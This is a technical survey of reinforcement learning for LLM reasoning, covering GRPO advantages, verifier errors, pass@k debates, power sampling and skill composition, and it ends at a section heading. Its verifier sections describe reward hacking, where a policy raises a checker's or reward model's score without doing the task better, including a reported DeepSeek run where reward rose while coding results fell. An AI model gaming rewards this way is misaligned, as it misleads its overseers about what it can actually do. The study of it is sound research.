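# Limits of reinforcement learning for reasoning: reward exploitation, incomplete verifiers and wrong answers from long chains

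## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its attempts a numerical score and adjusting the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. Its best-known successes are game-playing programs, some of which came to beat the strongest human players. Developers of large language models now use it to improve their models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result. The resulting models, called reasoning models, write a long working, known as the chain of thought, before they give an answer.

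Reinforcement learning usually starts from a base model, which pretraining has taught only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model gives every possible response to a question some probability, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different draws. A model that usually fails on a problem may therefore still solve it in one draw out of ten, or one out of a hundred, and reinforcement learning builds on those occasional successes. Papers call the model in training the policy, meaning its probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

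### One pass through the loop

The model being trained, called the policy, generates a group of responses to a prompt, such as a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. Each response has its own chain of thought and final answer. A verifier, which is a program or sometimes a second model, scores each response by comparing its final answer with the answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training software converts these scores into an advantage for each response, which is positive if the response scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It repeats this process with more prompts.

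Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem during this loop. The answer key contains only the final number.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning models, reports 16 responses per question, 32 questions per update and 10,400 updates. That comes to more than five million responses. Each could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or 65,536 late in the run.

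DeepSeek computed the advantage with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, now the standard choice in open research. For a response with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets a score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These scores always sum to zero, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes from this that pushing one response up necessarily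 pushes others down.

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the formula treats rare events:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the eight responses is right, it gets a large positive advantage. The formula fails in the last row, where the responses are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, giving zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the usual convention of setting every advantage in such a group to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the group's rewards then have no effect on the model's parameters.

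Groups in which every sample is right or every sample is wrong are common. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, a group of $G$ samples is uniform in this way with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, about 43% when it succeeds one time in ten, and about 92% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) works through this calculation and puts the share of groups without signal at 85% at the worst point of training. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* presents the effect as an advantage, calling GRPO a natural curriculum because learning concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The drawback is that a problem the model never solves contributes nothing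 to learning, however many times it comes up.

What remains is the update. For each response the software computes a ratio $\rho_i$: the probability the current model gives to that response, divided by the probability it had when the software sampled it. The quantity to maximise is, for each response,

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right)$$

This quantity increases when training raises the probability of a response with a positive advantage or lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage. The clip keeps the ratio inside a band around 1, so once a response has become more or less likely by a set factor, moving its probability further in that direction gains nothing. This limit matters because DeepSeek made 16 successive updates from each batch of 8,192 responses, and by the later updates the model had already moved away from the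 version that wrote them. Most recipes also penalize the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference copy. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

The update applies the same advantage to every token in a response. When a response contains a mistaken step but happens to reach the right answer, the mistaken step becomes more likely along with the correct ones.

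GRPO replaced an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which judges each response against the forecast of a separate value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, points out that the value model is typically about as large as the policy and therefore uses a lot of memory and computation. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it needs no value model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, long chains of thought also make the value model's forecasts less useful, because a model that keeps revising its work may later contradict what it wrote in the first half of a response. GRPO's advantages are largely convenience and lower computing requirements. In DeepSeek's own comparison, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its default setting but nearly as well after careful tuning.

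### Verifiers, and the words for their mistakes

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and tests whether it matches a reference. Unit tests run a program the model has written and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker, such as Lean's, mechanically confirms that a formal proof establishes the formal statement. A judge model is a language model that reads a response and gives a verdict. A preference model is separate from all of these. It learns from comparisons between responses to predict which one people would prefer, and it supplies the reward in the older practice of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

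The available verifiers limit which problems a model can practise on. DeepSeek trained its model on about 26,000 mathematics questions but left out proofs, because their correctness is hard to determine.

A verifier can also be wrong. The true reward is the one the designer wants, usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and the verifier's reward may differ from it. A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects, as when a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses these definitions and adds that the designer chooses what the true reward is. If the designer wants valid reasoning as well as a right answer, then a right answer that rests on a flawed argument is also a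 false positive when the verifier accepts it.

Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, so the verifier's mistakes change the update. Suppose two responses in the group of eight are correct. If the verifier rejects one of them over its notation, the other gets an advantage of +2.65, and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong responses. If the verifier instead accepts both correct responses and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, so the wrong response is reinforced as strongly as the correct ones.

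Thousands of such updates may lead to reward hacking, the fourth term, in which the policy gets higher rewards from the verifier without doing the intended task any better. If some feature of a response reliably gets a reward of 1 and the policy occasionally produces it, the ordinary update makes that feature more frequent, so reward hacking can arise without the model planning it.

To measure what a model can do at all, rather than what it does on a typical try, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. A larger k can raise the score a lot. A model that solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts has a 1% chance of passing at k = 1 and about a 92% chance at k = 256. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes pass@k from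 research on code generation and applies it to mathematics. The measure has a known weakness there, because a model with hundreds of tries may guess the right number, whereas it will hardly ever pass a full set of unit tests by guessing.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

When GRPO first appeared in February 2024, a learned reward model supplied the scores. That November, *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models after pretraining, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for using an automatic check instead. The recipe kept the usual setup for reinforcement learning from human feedback, including PPO, but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* calls the method novel, but also describes it as a simpler form of several earlier methods and notes that others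 had already done the same for mathematics alone.

Training used about 30,000 prompts: school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset, competition problems from MATH, and instructions with checkable constraints. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, probably because its accuracy was already 93.5%. In a side experiment, the developers added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward. The results got noisier, and they advised leaving those scores out.

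RLVR became famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. The experiment that drew attention was a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its base model, with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. It went straight to GRPO with two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, average accuracy climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%. (DeepSeek-R1 itself, the model meant for the public, went through further stages, including imitation of curated examples and some training against preference models.)

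DeepSeek said it used fixed rules for rewards on reasoning tasks because it had observed that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them to keep up takes extra computation and complicates the process. In one run against its own helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. When training the final R1 model, DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. For a while, much of the field treated rule-based rewards as nearly impossible to game.

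### Why people concluded that the training creates reasoning

R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in them and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. In one intermediate response, the model broke off an algebraic derivation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and began again. No one had given it examples of such behaviour at this stage. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as self-evolution and says of the model that "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

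People have understandably summarized this as the claim that reinforcement learning creates reasoning. Yue and colleagues dispute the claim but report that it is widely believed. They trace it to an analogy with Atari games and Go, where programs trained by reinforcement learning did find their own strategies.

The same DeepSeek paper also contains considerable evidence that the model's reasoning was not entirely a spontaneous discovery. Some of the lengthening came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum response length at step 8,200, a change to which the paper attributes a jump in both length and accuracy. The spikes in "wait" begin at about the same step, which makes them weaker evidence of spontaneous discovery. The base model had also seen plenty of worked reasoning before the first update, because its pretraining text included a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as some web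 pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation can unlock it. A year earlier, *DeepSeekMath* had found that reinforcement learning improved the answer a model gives most often without improving pass@k.

Experiments are needed to show whether reinforcement learning does more than redistribute what a model can already do. In any single update, the correctness reward can strengthen only responses that the policy has just produced, and a group with no correct response yields no signal. But the policy changes over training, and a line of reasoning that was very rare at step 1 might be common enough by step 5,000 to sample, score and build on.

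This leaves three questions. What does the training add to a model that could already produce some correct solutions? What does a verifier's reward of 0 or 1 fail to measure, and what does a policy learn from that gap? Why do long chains still so often end in a wrong answer, even though scores rose as the chains grew longer?

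## Whether training adds solutions or makes existing ones likelier

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never, so average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, for a pass@256 of about 99.7%, while the trained model reaches only 50% because it never solves B. The base model scores higher from seven attempts onwards.

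Someone who can ask only once should prefer the trained model, but its higher score came entirely from a problem the base model could already solve, and it can no longer solve the other one. Average accuracy can't distinguish this case from one where training produced solutions the base model never had, which is why much of the debate is about results when k is large.

### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Another group had trained a counterpart of each with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The comparison also included two models with unusually strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, and further pairs for programming and for problems with diagrams. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without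 worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and passed them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO started with a lead of nearly 30% on AIME 2024 but also lost that lead as k increased. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of that competition's 30 problems at least once, and its trained counterpart solved 19, all among those 23. The overlap was slightly less complete in programming, where the trained model solved 20 problems in one stretch of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, including one that the starting model had missed.

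The same researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six algorithms, among them PPO and GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered. On held-out problems from the same source, pass@1 landed between 23.8% and 28.1%, from a start of 10.2%, and every result was more than 40 points short of the base model's pass@256. The length of training mattered more, as the GRPO run shows:

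| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

These figures are milder than the paper's headline. After 150 steps, the model had lost less than a point of coverage on the held-out problems and gained one point on MATH-500 (a 500-problem test subset of MATH). At k = 256, all six algorithms beat the base model on MATH-500, and three slightly beat it on the held-out set. Most of the decline in held-out coverage came in the last 150 steps, when it fell by nearly three points while accuracy rose by almost nine points on the training problems and about one point on the held-out problems. That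 looks at least partly like overfitting to a small set of problems.

### Did the base model already have these solutions?

Yue and colleagues make a stronger claim than the curves alone support, which is that the base model could already produce every reasoning path the trained model uses. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a response of $T$ tokens it is

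$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the token in position $t$ once it has read the problem and everything before that token. They had the base model score the trained model's responses. The perplexities fell in the lower part of the range that the base model's own responses covered, so the trained model was writing text that the base model found quite ordinary.

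The test used only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. It also averages over tokens, which can hide a single unusual step that a solution depends on. Suppose the base model assigns high probability to every token in a 1,000-token response except one, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, so the response would look typical even though the base model would almost never write it.

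Their comparison with distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's solutions, is more informative. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains of thought, and its pass@k stayed clearly above the base model's at every k. So a model of this size can learn to solve more problems than its base model can. Reinforcement learning didn't achieve this in these runs, presumably because it trained the model only on its own samples, whereas distillation used text from a much larger one.

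### Why a trained model loses solutions

Nothing in the objective requires the model to give up on problem B. When training maximises reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal result has a known form, which Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, set out:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 or 0, this multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same factor and leaves the weights of incorrect ones unchanged. Raising success on problem A from 30% to 90% takes a factor of 21, and the same factor raises success on problem B from 2% to 30%. The ideal policy would solve both problems more often while keeping the correct solutions to each in their original proportions.

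In practice, training uses small samples. With groups of eight, about 85% of the groups for B contain no correct response and so provide no signal. Meanwhile, updates from A and thousands of other problems keep changing the same parameters, and an approach that works on most of them can easily displace the rare one that B needs. Correct solutions to a single problem can displace each other in a similar way, because those the model samples early become more likely to be sampled again.

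This account is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated, and the obvious remedies have only partly worked. Yue and colleagues sampled 32 responses per problem instead of 8, which improved pass@k slightly but left the base model ahead at large k. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the base model. They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes less likely tokens more probable, until its output was as varied as the base model's. That recovered some of the lost coverage but not all of it, so less varied sampling doesn't fully explain the loss.

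### Were the base model's extra successes guesses?

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of the base model's successes at large k may come from bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this accounts for the crossing. Pass@k is normally estimated by drawing $n$ responses to a problem, counting the $c$ successes, and computing the chance that a random k of them include at least one:

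$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Their alternative, CoT-pass@k, uses the same formula but counts a response in $c$ only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct.

The researchers compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain of thought several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which the base model couldn't have memorised because they came out after its training cutoff. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, an easier competition set, because the base model reaches those answers through correct reasoning within a few tries. On Minerva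 the trained model showed no improvement, which the researchers attributed to its training only on maths problems with integer answers.

The result relies on the verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is a weak basis for it. The researchers accepted a chain if any verdict, most verdicts or all verdicts approved it, and the result held under each rule. They also checked some of the judgments by hand. But repeated verdicts from one model share its biases. If the judge tends to approve complete, neatly presented solutions, it will favour a model that training has taught to write them, and combining its verdicts won't correct for that.

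Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. On GSM8K they chose the hardest problems each model had solved, those with an accuracy above zero but below 5%. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23 of 25. For AIME 2024 they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without showing any reasoning. They then found sound reasoning on five of six hard problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one.

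These numbers are tiny, and such solutions are hard to judge. The paper prints two of the base model's AIME answers as examples of correct reasoning. In one, about the belongings of 900 residents of a town, the model adds four ownership figures and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but whether this counts as a correct solution depends on how strictly the reader treats the arithmetic errors.

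Programming is a better test because guessing hardly helps, and Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there. In reply, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, another trained model, whose developers reported a lasting lead over its starting model on a newer version of LiveCodeBench. Guessing probably explains much of the crossing on AIME, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a reward for answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability $\beta$ (here just a probability, unrelated to the KL weight), and a fraction $p_c$ of responses reason soundly. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

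$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for sound reasoning,} \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $\alpha$ = 0.9, $\beta$ = 0.1 and $p_c$ = 0.2, sound responses get +1.46 on average and flawed ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer.

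The researchers acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining produces right answers for the wrong reasons. Even where it holds, the theorem describes sound reasoning becoming more common in a model that already produces some of it, which is compatible with the view that training makes existing solutions more likely. The two groups disagree instead about how many of the base model's rare successes should count.

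### What a large k can show

A base model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still solve it occasionally. If its true success rate were 0.1%, it would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. With 95% confidence, a complete run of failures rules out only success rates above roughly 1.2%. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually produce any solution, so "the base model can solve this" means little without a limit on the number of attempts. They defend their choice of limit by arguing that 128 or 1,024 attempts is feasible.

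The measurement is also noisiest at the crossing point. In the experiments, $n$ equaled the largest $k$ on each curve. At that $k$, the formula above scores each problem 1 if at least one of the $n$ responses succeeded and 0 otherwise, so each problem in a 30-problem competition counts for 3.3 percentage points.

Pass@k also doesn't distinguish between methods of solving a problem. If a trained model found a new route to a problem that the base model already solves another way, its score would be the same. A high pass@256 doesn't make a model useful by itself either, since someone still has to pick a correct answer out of 256 attempts. The results at large k do show that higher average accuracy after training doesn't imply that a model can solve more problems. Several open models of up to 32 billion parameters solved fewer at large k after training. None of these experiments involved a frontier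 system.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If training mostly concentrates probability on responses the base model already favours, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tried this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ (4 in the paper) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This makes likely responses much more likely and leaves unlikely ones with almost no probability.

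Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, whereas the power distribution sharpens it over complete responses. Suppose a response can begin in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation. The second has 60%, split evenly between three continuations of 20% each. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling weights the openings by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the second is chosen about 84% of the time. The power distribution weights the complete responses, which gives the first opening 0.4⁴ and the second three times 0.2⁴, so the first is chosen about 84% of the time. It favours a token that leads to one very likely continuation over a token that leads to many less likely ones, which is a sort of planning ahead.

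Calculating the power distribution exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything from there. It then compares the old and new versions' probabilities under the power distribution, corrected for how the program generated them. If the new version is more probable, the program keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the new version with a probability equal to the new version's corrected probability divided by the old one's. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The procedure generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

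On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained with GRPO on MATH. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside that training, it scored 57.3% and the GRPO version 53.7%. With more samples, it also kept the base model's coverage, while GRPO's levelled off. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) later cut the waiting time more than tenfold. They showed that the power distribution equals low-temperature sampling multiplied by a correction for what each token is likely to lead to, and estimated the correction from short trial continuations.

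Much of the gain was possible with less computation, though. Lowering the temperature alone brought Karan and Du's model to 69.0%. Talwar and colleagues showed that the samplers don't reach the power distribution with practical amounts of computation. One method keeps 64 partial responses and repeatedly copies the best, and by the end all 64 descended from only six distinct beginnings. It scored 70.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, while a cruder method that kept the most likely partial responses every 64 tokens scored 70.0%.

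To find out whether the power distribution was worth reaching, they fine-tuned models to match it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved to 78.4%, slightly better than with any sampler. The base model began giving very short answers, because every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so the likeliest responses are short. The samplers had avoided this problem only because they approximated the power distribution inaccurately. Mild sharpening, with a power of 1.5 instead of 4, improved pass@k at large k, so making likely responses likelier doesn't have to reduce coverage.

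Power sampling has more serious difficulty with hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AIME with 8,192 tokens per response. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 9.58% with power sampling, 10.00% with ordinary sampling and 16.67% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. A GRPO-trained version scored 23.13%. Across the AIME runs, power sampling left 22.4% of responses without a final answer, up from 12.2%. On MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training in three pairs of models. The paper's ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which may explain part of the contrast with Karan and Du's much larger improvement.

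On easy problems, the base model's likeliest response tends to be correct, so favouring likely text works nearly as well as training. On AIME, its likeliest answer is usually wrong, and then only a reward tied to correctness can favour the right one. The AIME result is strong evidence against the idea that training merely sharpens the base model's own preferences, but it doesn't rule out that training picks out solutions the base model already produces occasionally.

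### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

Zhang and colleagues then examined where in a response the improvement arises. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, where pass@1 rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then generated responses using both models together. At each position, they sampled from the base model if both models had the same most likely next token, and otherwise used the trained model's most likely token. The top tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and this mixture reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

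| What writes the response | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, forced to begin "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| Base model, forced to begin "Alright, I" | 11.61 | 35.00 |
| The same with "Alright", plus the base model's own favourite token at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Base model, plus the trained model's favourite token at disagreements | 18.44 | 43.33 |
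| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright, I have this problem". Making the base model start with just "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training, even though the word has no mathematical content. The exact figure is uncertain, because adding the next word of the opening cut the gain in half, and the base model's score varied from 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

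Imitating the trained model's visible habits was much less successful. The trained model writes "Wait", a sign of self-checking, 5.7 times per response on average, against 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by rule more than halved accuracy. Whatever the trained model learned about checking its work therefore includes when to do it. When the mixture solved problems the base model had failed, only 2.6% of the replacements were opening or pausing words, and three quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

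The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the mixture 9.7. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +10.7 points. Picking one of the two models at random for each response gave no such benefit, so the improvement came from combining them within a response. At least for this pair of models, then, it is possible to keep most of the accuracy gain without most of the loss of variety. The method is impractical because it runs both models at every token.

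The "few decisions the base model would not make" in the paper's subtitle amount to about 250 interventions per response, or 4% of an average of 6,217 tokens. The trained model also determined where to intervene, which required it to process the text at every step. The base model wrote the other 96% of the tokens, but it was continuing from text that included the trained model's replacements. The mixture's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the trained model's.

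This makes the distinction between adding solutions and making existing ones likelier less clear. Suppose that only ten of those 250 replacements matter for a given problem, and that the base model would have made each of them a third of the time. Each is an ordinary choice for the base model, but it would make all ten in only about one attempt in 59,000. At k = 256 such a solution would look new, even though training had only made ten familiar choices more likely. Stronger evidence of new ability would need problems that the base model fails even at the largest practical k and the trained model solves reliably. Experiments with prolonged training and with combinations of skills have looked for such problems.

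## When training produces skills the base model lacked

A problem the model never solves gives GRPO nothing to reinforce, and one it solves once in 10,000 attempts is nearly as useless. With eight responses per group, only about one group in 1,250 contains a correct response, so a run that visits each problem a few dozen times will probably never produce one.

Training on other material can raise a model's success rate on a problem until that problem starts to provide a training signal. Researchers have tried to do this by having models practice single steps, teaching sub-skills separately, ordering problems by difficulty, and training for much longer.

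### Practising single steps

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple calculation to argue that modest improvements in familiar steps can make an apparently impossible problem solvable. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and the errors are independent, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of its attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its attempts.

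They tested the idea on four artificial algebraic systems, including one based on Rubik's Cube and one on a simplified Enigma machine. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, meaning that the trained model succeeded in at least 12.5% of attempts. Its success rate on these newly solvable problems averaged about 60%. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

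The same improvement can look like sharpening when the original model is given more attempts. At a success rate of 0.24% per attempt, the original model has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024.

Practice on single steps also doesn't always carry over to problems with many steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or a search tree. Practice on single operations barely improved performance on sequences of operations, whereas practice on sequences generally helped with both. In the hardest tasks, which require merging the results of separate calculations, all the models were nearly perfect at the individual operations, but the accuracy of the model that had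 practised only those operations fell to almost zero on the full task as problems got longer.

The two results may differ because the models had different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' models started out poor at the unfamiliar operations, so learning to do single steps better also improved their chains. On He and colleagues' hardest tasks, the models could already do the steps but had trouble keeping track of intermediate results, which single-step practice doesn't teach.

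### Learning to compute f(g(x))

A model that knows two functions separately may not be able to combine them. Suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter. A model that knows both can turn "cat" into "tac" or "catt". To compute f(g("cat")), it has to apply g first, keep the result "catt", and reverse that to get "ttac". If it applies f first, it gets "tacc".

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran this kind of experiment with string functions. They taught a model the individual functions without showing it any combinations, then used reinforcement learning on combined problems. The model learned to compose functions, including in deeper nestings than it had practised. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that the experiment began with a large pretrained model, so training may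 have amplified patterns of composition the model had already learned. Pretraining text that includes computer code presumably contains many nested functions.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied the more practical combination of recalling facts from memory and reading new ones in the prompt. They wrote biographies of fictional people and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of the facts. One question asks what job is held by the business partner of a publication's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to recall the rest.

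Before any reinforcement learning, they compared a model that had learned recall and reading separately with one that had learned the combined task from worked examples. The table gives accuracy on combined questions, in percent:

| Supervised training | Familiar sequence of relations | New sequence of familiar relations | Sequence with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and reading separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
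| Combined task | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

The second model did far better until a question used a relation that had never appeared in its training questions. Its collapse from 90% to 18% suggests that it had largely memorised particular sequences of relations. (The paper's appendix gives 7.8%, not 18.4%, for what appears to be the same test, so the exact size of the collapse is uncertain.)

Reinforcement learning on the combined task then nearly doubled the separately taught model's accuracy in all three columns but barely improved models that had started with the combined task. Models that had learned only recall or only reading didn't generalize well either. With 512 attempts per question, the separately taught model still solved clearly more questions after reinforcement learning than before. For the model taught the combined task directly, that advantage had disappeared by 32 attempts.

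Reinforcement learning also changed the mistakes that remained. On questions that the separately taught model got wrong both before and after this training, its first error initially came 18.5% of the way through the reasoning on average, usually while it was using the prompt. After training, the first error came 71.8% of the way through and was usually a failure of recall. The model had become much better at connecting the two sources, although it still forgot facts.

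In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a conflicting result with a Qwen model of the same size. They taught it arithmetic modulo 11, replacing the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that it couldn't rely on familiar sums. They then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, in which the answer to one part became an input to the next. This worked well if the earlier supervised examples had included some two-part problems. Without the two-part problems, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model had learned the individual skills.

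### Why the composition experiments disagree

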